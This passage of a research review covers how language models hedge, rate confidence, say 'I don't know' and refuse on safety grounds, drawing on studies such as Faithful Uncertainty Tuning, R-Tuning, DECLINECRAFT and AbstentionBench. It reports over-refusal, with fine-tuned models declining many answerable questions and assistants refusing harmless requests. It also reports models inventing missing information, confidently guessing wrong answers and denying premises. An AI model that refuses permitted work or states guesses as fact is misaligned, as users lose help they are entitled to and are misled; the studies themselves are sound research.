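Preference training tends to remove hedges, and rewards based on scoring rules can teach a model to state accurate numbers. Eikema and colleagues tried to restore hedges by supervised fine-tuning alone, without telling the model which answers were right. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, draws ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from the model and estimates the confidence of each answer $a$ from the $N$ other answers $y_n$:

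$$C(a) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ contradicts } y_n]$$

A fixed table converts this number into a hedge, a second model adds the hedge to the answer, and the first model then trains on the results. Suppose nine of the ten answers are Canberra and one is Sydney. Each Canberra answer is contradicted by one of the other nine, so its confidence is 8/9, or 0.89, and its hedge is "very likely". The Sydney answer is contradicted by all nine others, so its confidence is 0 and its hedge is "impossible".

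The training data add a hedge to each answer without changing its content, so they preserve how often the model gives each answer. A model that learned from them perfectly would still name Sydney one time in ten, but with a hedge. Actual training came close to this. On PopQA, the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell from 23.6% to 21.9%, and the largest loss on any of the three question sets was 3.6 percentage points. When Eikema and colleagues sampled new answers, the mix of meanings had changed little.

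Faithfulness on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78. It was similar on two question sets the model had not trained on (0.76 and 0.77), and a different list of hedges worked equally well. The smaller OLMo model reached 0.79 and Tülu 3 reached 0.71.

About a third of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers on PopQA contained the hedge "impossible", and another fifth "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This reflects the model's uncertainty accurately, but it is an odd answer, since most people would say they didn't know. Like semantic entropy, the hedges reflect how consistently the model gives an answer rather than whether it is true, so a wrong answer that it gives nearly every time gets a hedge expressing high confidence.

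The tuned model writes its hedge without sampling other answers, so its activations must contain some information about how much those answers would vary. It also gave different hedges to different answers to the same question, which suggests it learned more than which sorts of question are hard. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, it attached "very likely" to Woody Allen and "almost impossible" to a wrong name. The hedge comes first in these replies, so the model could have chosen a name to fit it. A version that put the hedge after the answer still reached 0.73, which is harder to explain by the model fitting names to hedges.

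Tao and colleagues also used repeated answers to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge. The AUROC of its unprompted hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. The example replies it was trained on came from larger models that had seen the correct answers, so it was learning to state facts it may not have stored, as well as how to hedge them. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, by contrast, trains a model only on its own answers.

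### When a model computes its confidence

A model that reports 60% confidence in an answer might work out the figure only when asked, or it might have assessed the answer already. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities at Google DeepMind in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions to rate its confidence, and a colon, after which the model gave the rating.

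The line break is important because the model's activations there can depend only on the text up to that point, which doesn't include the question about confidence. If those activations already contain an assessment of the answer, changing them should change the later confidence rating.

When Kumaran and colleagues steered activations at the line break towards high or low confidence, the model's confidence rating rose or fell accordingly, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon had the same effect, but only in later layers, around 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did not change the rating. When they copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

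They also traced how the information travels by blocking attention between tokens in a shorter prompt. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break after the answer changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to store an assessment just after the answer and retrieve it later, though 21% is low enough to suggest that the information also takes other routes. Several of these results also held for a smaller Qwen model and a reasoning model.

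Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while token probabilities explained 10%, so the stored assessment contains more than how probable the answer's tokens were. The ratings were still slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

This is good evidence that a model draws on a signal it already has when asked for its confidence. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hedges, because the model stated every answer in the experiment without hedging, even though it had assessed them.

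In "I think it's Canberra", the hedge comes before the answer, when the model hasn't yet assessed that answer. Steering the model just before the answer didn't affect its later confidence rating. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found their direction at the end of the question, where it can influence the opening words of the response. Hedges and confidence ratings may therefore depend on different signals.

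In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found a similar separation in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and asked whether it was in the blue box. The correct answer is that it might be. The model's answers were wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, in 27% when "I don't know" was an option, and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

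Mazzaccara and colleagues then used a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, and found 20 that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Boosting these features corrected 32 of 34 answers whose wording was overconfident and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but lowered only one of 241 confidence ratings that were too high. Suppressing them removed all of the model's correct hedges, while suppressing the features most associated with certainty had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model sounds certain by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this.

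The ratings may have failed partly because the prompt asked for a rating without having the model answer first. A model could reasonably give a 5 because it is certain that the story leaves the question open. The stories also state all the relevant facts, so the experiment shows that hedges can follow what a text leaves open, but it doesn't show that they follow gaps in stored knowledge.

### Medical disclaimers

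A disclaimer can lower a reader's confidence even if the model has no doubt about its answer. "I'm not a doctor" remains true however much medicine a model learns, so models that give fewer disclaimers haven't necessarily become more certain or more knowledgeable.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, reported a steep fall in medical disclaimers. In early 2025 they put 500 medical questions to 17 language models released since 2022, asking each question three times. They searched the replies for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but did not count advice to see a doctor.

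| Year of release | Models | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These averages fit the rates reported for individual models, but the trend depends heavily on a few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies. If the nine models counted equally, it would account for more than six points of that year's 7.5% average.

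The study also reports that the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for X-rays, mammograms and skin photographs. The second figure can't be the average for the four 2025 models, because their rates average about 10%. Two gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very few, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type.

Models that diagnosed images more accurately included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64, which is the best evidence that better knowledge explains the fall. But newer models tend to be more accurate and have also been trained differently, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two caused it. It would be more informative to know whether a given model adds disclaimers more often when its diagnosis is wrong.

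Other details point to policy or training. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in its May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. A change that fast looks more like an adjustment to the model's manner than a gain in medical knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. It is unlikely to have known that much more about drug interactions, where a mistake can be fatal, than about mental health, so it had probably learned to treat mental health as a sensitive subject. Sharma and colleagues say they can't determine the cause, because companies don't disclose how they produce or remove disclaimers.

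The size of the fall also depends on what counts as a disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* also counted advice to see a professional, and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of replies. Disclaimer rates also vary with the format of the question. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every reply to 25 written questions about back pain, but in none of their replies to five questions with images.

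The style of the prompt can change how often a model hedges. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* concerns Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. In it, GPT-4o included a caution in 1.3% of its replies to one style of prompt and around 70% of its replies to another, though its medical knowledge was the same in both cases.

A disclaimer could still be useful if it appeared mainly on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked this with ten fictional cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of replies with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that could have harmed the patient.

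## Saying "I don't know"

In a knowledge refusal, a model declines to answer a question on the grounds that it doesn't know the answer. The model can err by stating something false or by declining a question it could have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal.

Models often answer even when the user invites them to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

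Kalai and colleagues trace such errors back to the base model. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text. They prove that a base model that fits its text well has to make some errors. Imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and false ones, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Half of the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors. If the model sorts a share $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ of them wrongly, then the share of its own output that is false satisfies

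$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of plausible valid statements, $E$ is the set of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small in a base model. For each person, one birthday is right and 364 are wrong, so $|V|/|E|$ is close to zero. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes them.

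No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can only memorise birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a body of text is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to predict that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An assistant can avoid these errors by declining to answer, if later training teaches it when to decline.

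### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to copy answers it can't produce on its own. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) therefore check which answers the model can produce before they write the training examples.

Suppose the training questions ask for Australia's capital and the year of an obscure treaty from 1745. The model answers each question once. It gives Canberra, which matches the answer key, so that question goes into a "certain" set. It wrongly gives 1743 for the treaty, so that question goes into an "uncertain" set. Zhang and colleagues then write an example for each question, containing the right answer from the key and the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The Canberra example ends "I am sure" and the treaty example ends "I am unsure". They then fine-tune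 the model on these examples.

In the main version of R-Tuning, the model first answers a user's new question. The program then adds the question about certainty and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. The model thus learns to mark its answers as sure or unsure, and the operator can withhold the unsure ones. But it also learns to write "1745", a fact it didn't have stored, although with a warning attached. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to what people mean by "I don't know".

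Zhang and colleagues tested the method on base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and calculated the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k} \big(R(k+1) - R(k)\big)\,P(k)$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of the $k$ most confident answers that are right, and $R(k)$ is the share of all right answers that are among them. On exam questions in subjects covered by the training, the largest model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest barely improved, from 24.2 to 25.0. On factual questions from unfamiliar domains, the largest model gained 13 points and the middle one lost more than 3. Average precision rises both when a model gets more answers right and when its confidence separates right from wrong, so these gains aren't purely gains in self-knowledge.

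Another variant sorts the questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers get the label "unsure". This variant generally scored higher than the original method, perhaps because ten answers give more information than one.

### Where over-refusal comes from

Some over-refusal comes from the training labels. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 600 of 1,000 training questions and produces them 90% of the time, and it guesses right on 10% of the other 400. If each question is labelled after a single attempt, 60 questions whose answers the model has stored are labelled "unsure", and 40 lucky guesses are labelled "sure". Labelling half of all the questions "unsure" would be worse for this model, because at least 100 of the 600 would get the wrong label.

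The fine-tuned model then has to generalise from these examples to new questions, using whatever in its activations separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Where the activations for the two overlap, a model that declines more of the questions it would get wrong will also decline more that it would get right.

A common way of reporting results hides this cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate accuracy as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model was willing to answer. A model that answers only its ten safest questions out of 100, and gets all ten right, scores 100%. (Average precision doesn't have this flaw, since it ranks all the answers.)

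In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured the downside directly, using questions about the video game Minecraft. They collected the game's wiki pages as of the end of March 2025 and had a language model write 700 questions that those pages answer. Another 300 questions are about features that the wiki documented only later. In the main test, each model received a question and five passages from the March 2025 pages, and could also use what it had learned in training.

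One of the 300 questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, tested without the passages, made up a figure of 8. Qwen3 32B, in its reasoning mode, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item in the game and so would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. They don't count it as a correct abstention, because nothing available to the model could establish that the item doesn't exist.

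They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, and compared each with the model it came from.

| Fine-tuned model | Correct abstention, before and after | Answerable questions attempted afterwards | Accuracy on answerable questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
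| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 73.1% | 49.1% → 44.9% |

(A refusal counts as wrong in the last column.)

The smaller Trust-Align model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its parent scored 43.2% on those 395 and 49.1% on the full set, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average for the parent. If the model had declined only questions its parent couldn't answer, the parent would have scored close to zero on them. The comparison is a little unfair to the Trust-Align model, because its developers had trained it to answer only from the documents supplied. But for 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages supplied included the one needed, so missing passages can explain only a small part of the refusals.

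Most of the change in Abstain-R1 came from its prompt. Thakur and colleagues ran it with the prompt template its developers had used in training. When they gave the same template to its parent model, without fine-tuning, correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, and the parent attempted 75.9% of answerable questions.

Some models do much better with no special training. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. So a model that can distinguish the two kinds of question can abstain correctly at a high rate without refusing many answerable ones. The three models in the table are much smaller than Gemma, though, and may not have been able to match it.

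### Familiar names and false recall

A base model already has one signal that could help with saying "I don't know". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied a base model using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

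The same directions causally affected when the chat version of the model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism. This is good evidence for the connection view of "I don't know", since the phrase depends on a signal that existed before anyone trained the model to use it. The finding also fits the small Classical Chinese model, which had an internal sign of unfamiliarity but no training to connect it to the phrase. The directions also disrupted the later parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name to the point where it writes the answer, though Ferrando and colleagues describe this part of their work as an initial exploration.

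Recognising a person's name is different from knowing a particular fact about them. A model that has read a great deal about Barack Obama may still get his birthplace wrong, and a signal of familiarity would then push it towards answering. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers into two kinds. If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it probably has nothing stored about her and is guessing a likely city, which the paper calls an unassociated error. If it completes the same sentence about Obama with "Chicago", it is making an associated error, because it is drawing on a strong link between him and the city that doesn't concern his birth.

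To sort real errors into these kinds, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution $P$ and the blocked one $Q$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

An error counts as associated if the divergence is larger than the average for correct answers. The rule is crude, since some correct answers must also fall below that average. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 3,506 correct answers, and the rule classed 1,406 of its errors as associated and 7,381 as unassociated.

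Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Information about the name flowed to the end of the sentence about as strongly in both cases. The sorting rule partly guarantees this, but corrupting the name's activations, which the rule doesn't involve, also affected both similarly. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in the Llama model.

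| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The measure in the last row uses no information from the model, yet it separates unassociated errors from correct answers slightly better than the model's probabilities. A probe that detects these errors could therefore be detecting little more than how famous the subject is.

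Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. The states still carry some information about truth, since the best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, well above chance. The study covered only single facts in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but its result matches Sadeghi and Becker's finding that steering towards "unknown" had little effect on wrong answers that models gave nearly every time.

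Refusal training also affects the two kinds of error differently. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had been answering correctly. When they trained the model on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated ones. They argue that the activations for associated errors are too varied, and overlap too much with those for correct answers, for the model to learn a general rule.

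Associated errors matter most for well-known subjects, which are probably what people ask about most. Among the most popular third or so of subjects, 52% of the Llama model's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If the first set of refusal rates applied to 100 such questions, the model would decline 28 that it would have got wrong through ignorance, 4 through a false association and 15 that it would have got right. Its accuracy on the remaining 53 would rise from 52% to 69%, but about a third of its refusals would be unnecessary, and most of its remaining errors would be associated errors.

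### Why guessing pays

Under ordinary grading, a model gains little by saying "I don't know", even if it has a good signal of its own ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this by comparing Model A, which always says when it is unsure, with an otherwise identical Model B, which always guesses instead.

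Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A says "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Developers who choose models by benchmark score will keep choosing B. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks need different scoring, because adding tests for false answers won't change this while those benchmarks keep penalising doubt.

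One way to do this is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the question. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, its average score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the average score is $4p - 3$. An answer with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance gains nothing, and one with a 50% chance loses a whole point. Model A would still score 60, but Model B would score $64 - 36 \times 3 = -44$. The scoring rules that train models to state accurate confidence work on the same principle, but here the model only has to decide whether to answer.

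A penalty can't help a model that is confident in a wrong answer. If a model gives Chicago a 95% chance of being Obama's birthplace, it should answer at this threshold and will lose 3 points. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, an answer's probability was useless for detecting associated errors, so changing the scoring would mainly reduce the other kind.

### What reasoning training removes

The argument about benchmarks concerns developers' incentives but doesn't measure how much those incentives change a model. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of a similar reward during training. They used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. With every problem, they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. But every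 problem had an answer, so that reply always earned zero, the same as a mistake.

The models learned to say "I don't know" less often. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models showed similar drops, as expected from the scoring argument.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had another model, o3-mini, rewrite ordinary problems so that something was missing, vague or contradictory. One problem about choosing subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015, for example, became a problem about subsets of "some positive integers". On these problems, only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares training with and without them. (The first three rows give the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.)

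| Test | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, declined | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Rewritten competition problems, declined | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| School maths problems, correct | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| AMC 2023 competition, correct | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

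The smallest model hardly changed on the mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of its training set. A small change in the training data made the two larger models say "I don't know" again, and much more often than they originally had.

The test doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that these models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. They base it on the fact that the training used only mathematics, yet the models also declined factual questions such as where all aliens are located. But all the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics, so they can't show whether the Qwen assistant would also decline to name the capital of Australia.

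The new reward can also teach over-refusal. Suppose the model assigns probability $q$ to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it were answerable. Declining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$. Declining therefore earns more when $q$ is above 47% for a problem the model would solve nine times in ten, but the threshold falls to 9% for one it would solve one time in ten. This encourages the model to decline problems that are merely hard, which may partly explain the drop in accuracy on the AMC competition, though that test has only 40 problems. Mistakes in the data may also have contributed, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems weren't valid unanswerable ones.

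*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline across a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information, such as one that asks for a dog's dose of a medicine prescribed per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Many of the questions test whether a model notices that information is missing from the question, rather than from what the model has stored. A language model classified each reply as abstaining or not, counting requests for clarification and clear statements of doubt as well as refusals. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

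Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from, one based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training improved accuracy on answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it and solved the problem anyway. Increasing the Qwen-based model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

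Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training, to see which stage was responsible. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered abstention overall. The team suspects that the fine-tuning data contained too few questions with missing information and that rewarding definite answers discourages doubt. Shi and colleagues' experiment supports both explanations, since adding problems with missing information and rewarding refusals on them reversed the decline.

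The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still finished with a definite answer. So training can leave doubt in the reasoning and remove it from the answer users read. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without many more needless refusals, which also suggests that they kept some ability to tell when to abstain.

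Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still have the problem. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash but not the leading systems of autumn 2026. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention. Thirteen of the models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on without changing the parameters. When the models had no passages from the wiki, switching it on lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. With the passages, it made no clear difference overall.

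When the models reasoned without the passages, more than half of the abstentions that disappeared became premise denials. For example, a model that would otherwise have said it didn't know about copper horse armour says, after reasoning, that there is no such thing. Thakur and colleagues report that their finding about reasoning changes if premise denials count as abstentions, so part of the effect is a change in how the models decline.

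## Refusing on safety grounds

In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because answering could do harm or would break its developer's policy. The model may well have the answer stored, but this section concerns how it represents the request. A mismatch occurs when the model refuses a request it represents as harmless.

### Three meanings of "I can't"

An assistant that says "I can't give you that phone number" may have no way to look numbers up, may not have this number stored, or may be following a rule against sharing private information. The user needs a different tool in the first case and a better-informed source in the second, but could get the same sentence in all three. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish "cannot" from "should not" refusals by the reason for refusing, which the words "I can't" don't reveal.

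Many refusals state a reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. A language model sorted the refusals by whether they gave no reason, claimed a lack of ability, cited the assistant's rules, or called the request harmful, illegal or wrong. Its labels matched human labels on 72 of 77 refusals. Most of the 16 models mainly called the request harmful, illegal or wrong. Li and colleagues point out that the choice of reason also assigns responsibility, since claiming inability places it on the assistant, citing a rule places it on the company, and objecting on ethical grounds places it on the user.

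A stated reason resolves the ambiguity only if it is the real one, and a model can learn to write "that would be illegal" from example replies just as it learns to write "I can't". Models also sometimes say they are refusing and then do the task, or say they will do it and then don't, so Li and colleagues judged each reply by what it delivered.

### Where a model represents harm

To find out whether a model's refusals follow its internal judgement of harm, researchers need to measure the two separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, did this in three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They compared the activations at the last word of the user's request with those at the last template marker before the reply. Activations at both positions can carry information about the whole request.

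At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average their activations $h$ were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, and a positive score groups a request with the harmful requests that the model refused. When a model behaves as intended, harm and refusal go together and the score can't separate them, so the useful cases are the model's mistakes. For example, when asked for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", Llama 3 replied that it couldn't provide information on how to do that and suggested a career counsellor.

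Harmless requests that the models refused were on average closer to the harmless group at the last word of the request, but closer to the refused group at the last marker. So these models usually represented such requests as harmless and refused them anyway. Zhao and colleagues think this supports an older suggestion that superficial features of a request, such as the word "sever", can trigger a refusal.

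The reading at the last word also worked fairly well on individual requests. It classified all the harmless requests that Llama 2 refused as harmless, along with 92% of those that Qwen2 refused and 79% of those that Llama 3 refused. Of the harmful requests that the models answered, it classified 94% as harmful in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The two newer models may have answered many of these requests because they failed to represent the harm.

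Shared style might partly explain why the refused harmless requests resembled the harmless group. The refused requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle", and the answered harmless requests included other XSTest questions. But style alone wouldn't explain why the same refused requests moved to the other group a few tokens later.

Steering gives better evidence that the first reading is about harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last word and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harm direction was much less effective. But a refusal doesn't show whether steering changed the model's assessment or only made a refusal phrase more likely. So they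 added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

Now a harmless request should get "No", the more refusal-like answer. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the direction represents harm. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because a push towards negative words would produce "No" whether or not the judgement had changed.

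The harm directions also varied more with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The model seems to distinguish several kinds of harm but refuse them all in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and don't claim that larger models work the same way.

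### Differences between model families

Models represent more about right and wrong than harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked how much these other moral representations affect refusal in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The study began with three directions that separate morally loaded text, such as a story about returning extra change, from neutral text on similar subjects.

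In OLMo 3, whose developers released copies from throughout training, these moral directions formed while the model was still learning to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then shifted them, and later training left them almost unchanged. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a Llama assistant's refusal direction had little in common with its base model's.

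Reblitz-Richardson then used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and another for help keeping honest records of them. Copying activations from one request into the other shifts the model's internal refusal signal. The study then copied only the part of the activations that lies along chosen directions, to measure how much of the full effect those directions account for. It did the same for the model's moral judgement, its signal of approval or disapproval.

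| Model | Refusal, harm direction only | Refusal, broader moral directions | Moral judgement, broader moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

(A value of 1 would mean that the directions carry the whole effect.)

In OLMo, the broader moral directions accounted for most of the effect on judgement, but for no more of the effect on refusal than the harm direction did alone. In Llama, they accounted for similar shares of both effects. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow sense of harm in OLMo, and on much more of what the model represents about right and wrong in Llama. Qwen fell in between, but its 19 pairs of requests were too few to tell which model it resembles.

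The conclusion about OLMo is less secure than the paper's title suggests. With 42 pairs, an interval for the difference between refusal and judgement still included zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one test, so there was little refusal behaviour to explain. Because the harm direction accounted for only a third of the effect on refusal, most of what moved OLMo's refusal signal remains unidentified.

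The refusal direction in the fourth model, a reasoning model called GPT-OSS, was closer to harm than to other moral content (0.49 compared with 0.13), though Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the copying test on it. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with analyses that made harmless requests look harmful, it refused all seven requests tested. A reasoning model may therefore base a refusal on what it has just written about a request, even when the request is harmless.

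### Not knowing and not being allowed

Models usually learn to say "I don't know" and to decline harmful requests from separate datasets, but the resulting replies look alike. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two kinds of refusal are also similar inside the model. They wrote sets of four matched prompts. In a made-up example, "How can I find the phone number for…" might end with a company that doesn't exist, which calls for a knowledge refusal, or with a private individual, which calls for a safety refusal. The other two prompts are controls that the model should answer, such as the same question about a real company and about a public library.

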